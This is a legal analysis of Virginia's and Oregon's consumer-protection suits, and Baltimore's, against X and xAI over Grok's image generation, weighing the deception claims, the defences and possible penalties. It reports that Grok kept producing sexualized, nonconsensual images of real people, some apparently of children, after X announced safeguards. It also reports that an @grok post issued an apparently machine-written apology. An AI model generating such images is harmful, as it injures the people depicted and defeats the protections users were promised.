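According to Rankin, Virginia accuses the companies of "misrepresenting that they implemented and enforced safeguards" to protect consumers from harmful sexualized images. Virginia could lose on whether they implemented safeguards and still win on whether they enforced them. Grok did have some filters, but the state can argue that the companies didn't enforce the limits they advertised. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia also accuses the companies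 of intentionally concealing risks.

The Virginia Consumer Protection Act (VCPA) forbids businesses from misrepresenting the characteristics, uses or benefits of their goods or services. A catch-all clause also forbids "any other deception, fraud, false pretense, false promise, or misrepresentation" in a consumer transaction. A false claim that a photo is safe from Grok could fall under either provision.

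Oregon makes three claims under its Unlawful Trade Practices Act (UTPA):

- **Misrepresentation.** The act forbids a business to claim that its goods or services have characteristics or qualities they lack. This claim is much like Virginia's.
- **Failure to disclose.** When a business delivers a product, it must disclose "any known material defect or material nonconformity." Oregon says the companies knew that Grok had serious defects and didn't tell the people who received it.
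- **Unconscionable tactics.** The act's examples include knowingly taking advantage of a customer's ignorance. Oregon argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself such a tactic.

The second claim requires proof of what the companies knew, so it depends heavily on the warnings they received before December 2025. It also seems to conflict with Rayfield's statement that the lack of safety measures was "a feature, not a bug," and the companies could ask how a feature can also be a defect. Oregon has a good answer, since a product can work exactly as its designers intended and still pose a danger that the companies should have disclosed to buyers.

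The third claim is the most ambitious because Oregon could win it even if everything the companies published was true. But the act's examples mostly concern a business exploiting its own customer in a deal. Oregon has to apply that idea to a case in which one user harms another user or someone who isn't a user.

### Which statements do they call false?

According to Silverman, Oregon's complaint cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation, xAI's rules against sexually exploiting children, and X's announcement of 14 January. Virginia calls X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading."

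The City of Baltimore quotes the underlying rules at greater length. In its rules dated 1 January 2025, X claimed "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation." It allowed only "consensually produced and distributed adult nudity or sexual behavior" and banned posting intimate images made or shared without consent. xAI's acceptable use policy, dated the next day, banned pornographic depictions of real people's likenesses and the sexualization or exploitation of children.

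These are rules for users, and the companies could argue that a rule isn't a factual claim about how well it works. Baltimore's lawyers reply that people reasonably read such rules as assurances, and that Grok, the company's own product, was breaking them. The second point is stronger because "zero tolerance" is harder to defend when the company's own account posts the image. When a user breaks the rule, the phrase may be too vague to prove false.

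Baltimore also quotes Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, who told the US Senate in January 2024 that X's child exploitation policy could cover "computer-generated images." She said X's ban on nonconsensual nudity included digitally putting someone's face on another person's nude body. Her testimony makes it hard for X to argue that its rules were never meant for deepfakes. But she was speaking to senators, almost two years before X users got Grok's editing tools, so her testimony is weaker evidence of what the company told consumers about Grok.

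The city treats one of Grok's posts as an admission. Around New Year 2026, the @grok account wrote that there had been "isolated cases" of images showing minors in minimal clothing and that xAI had safeguards but was improving them. The post ended with a count of its characters, which strongly suggests that the chatbot wrote it and no employee checked it. A court might still hold the company responsible for what its account publishes. But the post is very weak evidence of what managers knew, because a chatbot can generate an apology without any information about what happened.

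The January announcement is much more specific. According to Silverman, X said through its Safety account that technological measures now prevented @grok from making these edits, which is a factual claim that is either true or false.

In that announcement, X also said it removed high-priority content, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and nonconsensual nudity. Yet 29 of the sexualized images of apparent children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still online the next day. This seems to conflict with X's statement, although not every image in the sample would necessarily meet the legal definition of CSAM.

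### Did the January restriction work?

Reporters began testing Grok almost immediately. Baltimore's lawyers cite investigations by WIRED and The Washington Post, both published the day after the announcement. Claims Journal reports later findings by Reuters and Virginia's investigators.

| Who | When | Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | Published 15 January | Grok's separate app | It still undressed women in images |
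| WIRED | Published 15 January | Grok's new safeguards | The "undressing" problem wasn't fixed |
| Reuters | February | Grok; the product isn't specified | It sexualized people even when told they hadn't consented |
| Researchers at Delft University of Technology | 19 February to 27 March | Public conversations with @grok on X | It fulfilled 1,526 apparent requests for intimate images of real people |
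| Virginia's investigators | Shortly before the November suit | Grok's image moderation | Results were inconsistent |

The third column matters because X's promise about editing real people covered the @grok account on X. The Washington Post's test of the app doesn't show that this promise was false, but it supports the argument that X misled people by announcing a fix in one place while the same company left a similar tool working in another. Virginia makes this argument when it says that users could still create nonconsensual images through the app and website. Its success depends on how an ordinary reader would have understood the announcement, and many would have thought that Grok had stopped undressing people.

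The Delft study is the best evidence against the promise itself, because the researchers looked at @grok on X and a person checked every case counted in the study. X could answer that it never claimed perfection, and that these cases were only about 3 percent of the conversations in which Grok made an image.

So a court may have to decide what "preventing" means. X could argue that its filter works like a seat belt, which prevents deaths but not all of them. But X told people that @grok would no longer do a specific thing. A woman deciding whether to post a holiday photo would not have guessed that @grok was still fulfilling hundreds of requests for it a week.

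Much less is known about how Grok behaves now. Virginia's investigators found that it sometimes refused and sometimes didn't. That is compatible with SpaceXSI's account of its protections, since a system designed to refuse may still fail. The accounts of Virginia's tests don't give the number of attempts or failures, so we can't tell from them whether Grok fails half the time or one time in a hundred.

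Rayfield accused the company of lying about "non-existent safety measures," as quoted by Silverman, which goes further than this evidence allows. Grok had safety measures, and in his own complaint Rayfield claims, more carefully, that they were inadequate.

### Selling nudity while promising protection

Two of the states' claims seem incompatible. They say the companies openly sold a spicy mode built to produce nudity, but also told people they were protected from sexual images. If everyone knew that Grok made nudes, it is hard to see who was deceived.

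The two claims are consistent if they concern different images, since a company can sell nude pictures of invented adults while promising not to make them of real people. Musk made this distinction on 14 January, the day of X's announcement. In a post reproduced by Popular AI, he wrote that with adult content enabled, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)." He compared the standard to R-rated films.

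The claims also concern different audiences. Someone who chose Spicy knew what the button was for, but someone who posted a graduation photo on X had no reason to think the company's permissive attitude to adult content put her at risk, especially if she had read that X allowed only consensual nudity. Stanciuc quotes Jones as saying that the companies had told consumers "time and again" that they were protected from abuse, which "was false."

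Still, a defense lawyer could point to Virginia's phrase "built to produce nudity" and ask whether the state objects to adult nudity, which is generally lawful. If the state says no, the lawyer can argue that spicy mode was a lawful product with a clear rule against using it on real people, and that the users who broke the rule are to blame. If the state says the mode was meant for undressing real people, the state has to prove that intent.

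The companies' lawyer could also point to xAI's marketing, which the states quote. Since 2023, xAI had told the public that Grok would answer questions other systems refused. The lawyer could argue that a customer who had read this couldn't reasonably have expected strict safeguards.

That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because people can know that Grok makes risky jokes without expecting it to digitally undress their daughter in an image. Musk's post also hurts the companies, because it is another public assurance that real people were off limits. But his words "supposed to" help them a little, since he was describing how Grok should behave, not guaranteeing that it would.

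The states' deception case would be stronger if they kept the two kinds of image separate in court and spent less time on the word "spicy." They need to prove that the companies made a promise about real people and broke it, not that spicy mode is shocking.

### Blaming the users

This is the one defense the companies have clearly raised. SpaceXSI made it in its November statement and has also sued some of the users.

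The attorneys general acknowledged in their January letter that users bear some of the blame. But they also said there was evidence that Grok promoted these images and made them easy to produce with "the click of a button," according to Kelley Drye.

Blaming users is a limited defense against the deception claims. If X told people that @grok couldn't do something it could do, the statement was false regardless of who typed the request. The defense is stronger against Oregon's claim about unconscionable tactics, which requires the state to show that releasing Grok was itself wrongful. It would also matter for penalties if the companies could show that they honestly believed their filters worked and that determined users defeated them in ways nobody could have expected.

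### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. Social media companies usually rely on it as a defense, and X has good reason to consider it. Reports of the Virginia and Oregon cases don't yet describe the companies raising it.

The law protects a company only for content from another source, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content counts as a source. Baltimore's lawyers therefore argue that Grok "functions as the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool." The company could reply that the user supplied the photo and the idea, and that Grok did what photo-editing software does. But editing software doesn't invent a body, and on the ordinary meaning of the words, a company whose model draws a nude is at least partly responsible for creating it.

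X Corp. has a better argument than SpaceXSI because it can present itself as the host of users' content. If a user makes an image privately in the Grok app and posts it on X, the post looks much like any other user content. X Corp. might even argue that images from @grok came from a legally separate company. A judge may be skeptical of that, since Baltimore says xAI had owned X Corp. outright since March 2025.

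The states have also framed their main claims to avoid Section 230. They are suing over what the companies said about their own products, including an announcement X wrote itself. Section 230 is a stronger defense against any part of the case that would punish X simply for leaving users' images online.

### Free speech and other arguments

xAI has made constitutional arguments against other states' laws. It sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law on "algorithmic discrimination," meaning AI decisions that treat some groups of people unfairly, as Woodruff (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*, reported. xAI argued that Colorado was trying to build its own opinions into AI products, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). It has also challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification technology.

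Those cases concern laws that govern how a developer's AI may behave. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives a business little protection for false statements about what it sells. A court can therefore punish a company for a misleading promise about safeguards without deciding what Grok may draw. The free speech argument would be stronger if a state asked a court to stop Grok from making lawful adult images of invented people.

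The company has used a different defense in Britain, where the lawmaker Jess Asato is suing because users had Grok generate sexualized images of her. Claims Journal reports that the company denies her claims and argues that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach a person's right to privacy. That argument wouldn't answer a deception claim, which doesn't depend on privacy. It also fits poorly with SpaceXSI's public statement that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. If a fabricated image of a real woman is harmless because everyone knows it is fake, the company has no obvious reason to ban it.

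SpaceX, the parent company, can argue more narrowly that it didn't make the January announcement, because X did so before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The states would then have to show that SpaceX took on xAI's legal responsibilities or kept repeating the assurances afterward.

### What the TikTok and Baltimore cases add

The October 2025 ruling against TikTok is the most useful precedent for Virginia because it came from the same court under the same act. Virginia had alleged that TikTok designed its app to be addictive for teenagers and misled parents by presenting it as suitable for children over 12. According to the Virginia Attorney General's Office, the judge held that the state's claims were not blocked by Section 230, the First Amendment or federal preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

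On Section 230, Virginia's case against the Grok companies looks stronger than its case against TikTok, because Grok made the images itself, while TikTok mostly showed videos made by other users. The TikTok ruling also makes it harder to argue that the VCPA doesn't cover a free service, since people don't pay to join TikTok either.

The ruling doesn't bind other trial judges, even in the same courthouse, and a different judge may hear this case. The judge who issued it also had to assume that Virginia's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't show how hard they are to prove. Oregon courts may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

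Baltimore's suit raises most of the same issues and began eight months earlier, but it has given the states little to rely on so far. News reports of the November filings mention no ruling in it. When the city sued in March, Technical.ly, a local technology news site, expected the case to be difficult. Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told the site that cities often do better under state consumer laws than under their own. Baltimore is relying on its own ordinance, a difficulty Virginia and Oregon don't face.

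Technical.ly also reported on the risk of federal interference. In December 2025, President Trump threatened to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI, but the policy his administration set out in March exempted general consumer protection laws. That exemption makes a federal challenge less likely, though the companies could still argue that federal law preempts the states' claims.

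### What could the courts order?

Both states want civil penalties, the return of profits and a court order to stop the unlawful conduct (an injunction). Popular AI reports that Virginia also wants money returned to consumers (restitution). Many people used X and Grok for free, so they may have no payment to get back.

The VCPA allows up to $2,500 for each willful violation, and the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Suppose X publishes one false promise, 1,000 Virginians read it, and Grok then alters 5,000 of their photos. The maximum is $2,500 if the court counts the promise, $2.5 million if it counts each reader, and $12.5 million if it counts each altered photo.

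Jones refers to millions of Virginians with X accounts. If the court counted one violation for each of two million of them, the maximum penalty would be $5 billion. Judges can award far less, and a judge might well think a penalty of that size was absurd for one announcement.

Oregon's cap is ten times as high, at $25,000 for each willful violation. The state will specify at trial how much it wants, and it asks the court to count every misrepresentation, omission and unconscionable tactic separately. If Oregon proved three false statements, one omission and one tactic, and the court counted each only once, the maximum would be $125,000, a negligible amount for SpaceX. To get a penalty large enough to matter to the company, Oregon also needs the court to count each violation once for every person affected.

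It also matters whether a violation was "willful." In Oregon, that includes cases where a business should have known it was breaking the law, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone knew. In Virginia, the state can use as evidence of willfulness that a business continued a practice after the attorney general notified it by certified mail that the practice was illegal. The January letter from 35 attorneys general gave xAI notice in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether the letter meets Virginia's formal test.

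Disgorgement, an order to give up profits, has no fixed cap. Nanguneri (2026), in *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized AI deepfakes*, says Oregon is asking for any profits the company made from the tool. Popular AI describes a narrower request for gains tied to the violations, which a court is more likely to grant. The states would then have to separate money earned through deception from money Grok would have earned anyway, which isn't possible with the publicly available figures.

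The injunction could matter more than the money, depending on how the judge words it. If the order only forbids false statements, the companies could comply either by making Grok refuse or by no longer promising that it will. X could delete "zero tolerance" from its rules, warn users that strangers may alter their photos, and leave the image tool as it is.

Few companies would want to publish that warning, and other laws on sexual images would still apply. But they could publish it, which is why Oregon's claim about unconscionable tactics is worth the extra difficulty. If Oregon wins that claim, the judge will have a basis for ordering changes to Grok itself, such as blocking edits that undress real people, both on X and in Grok's app and website.
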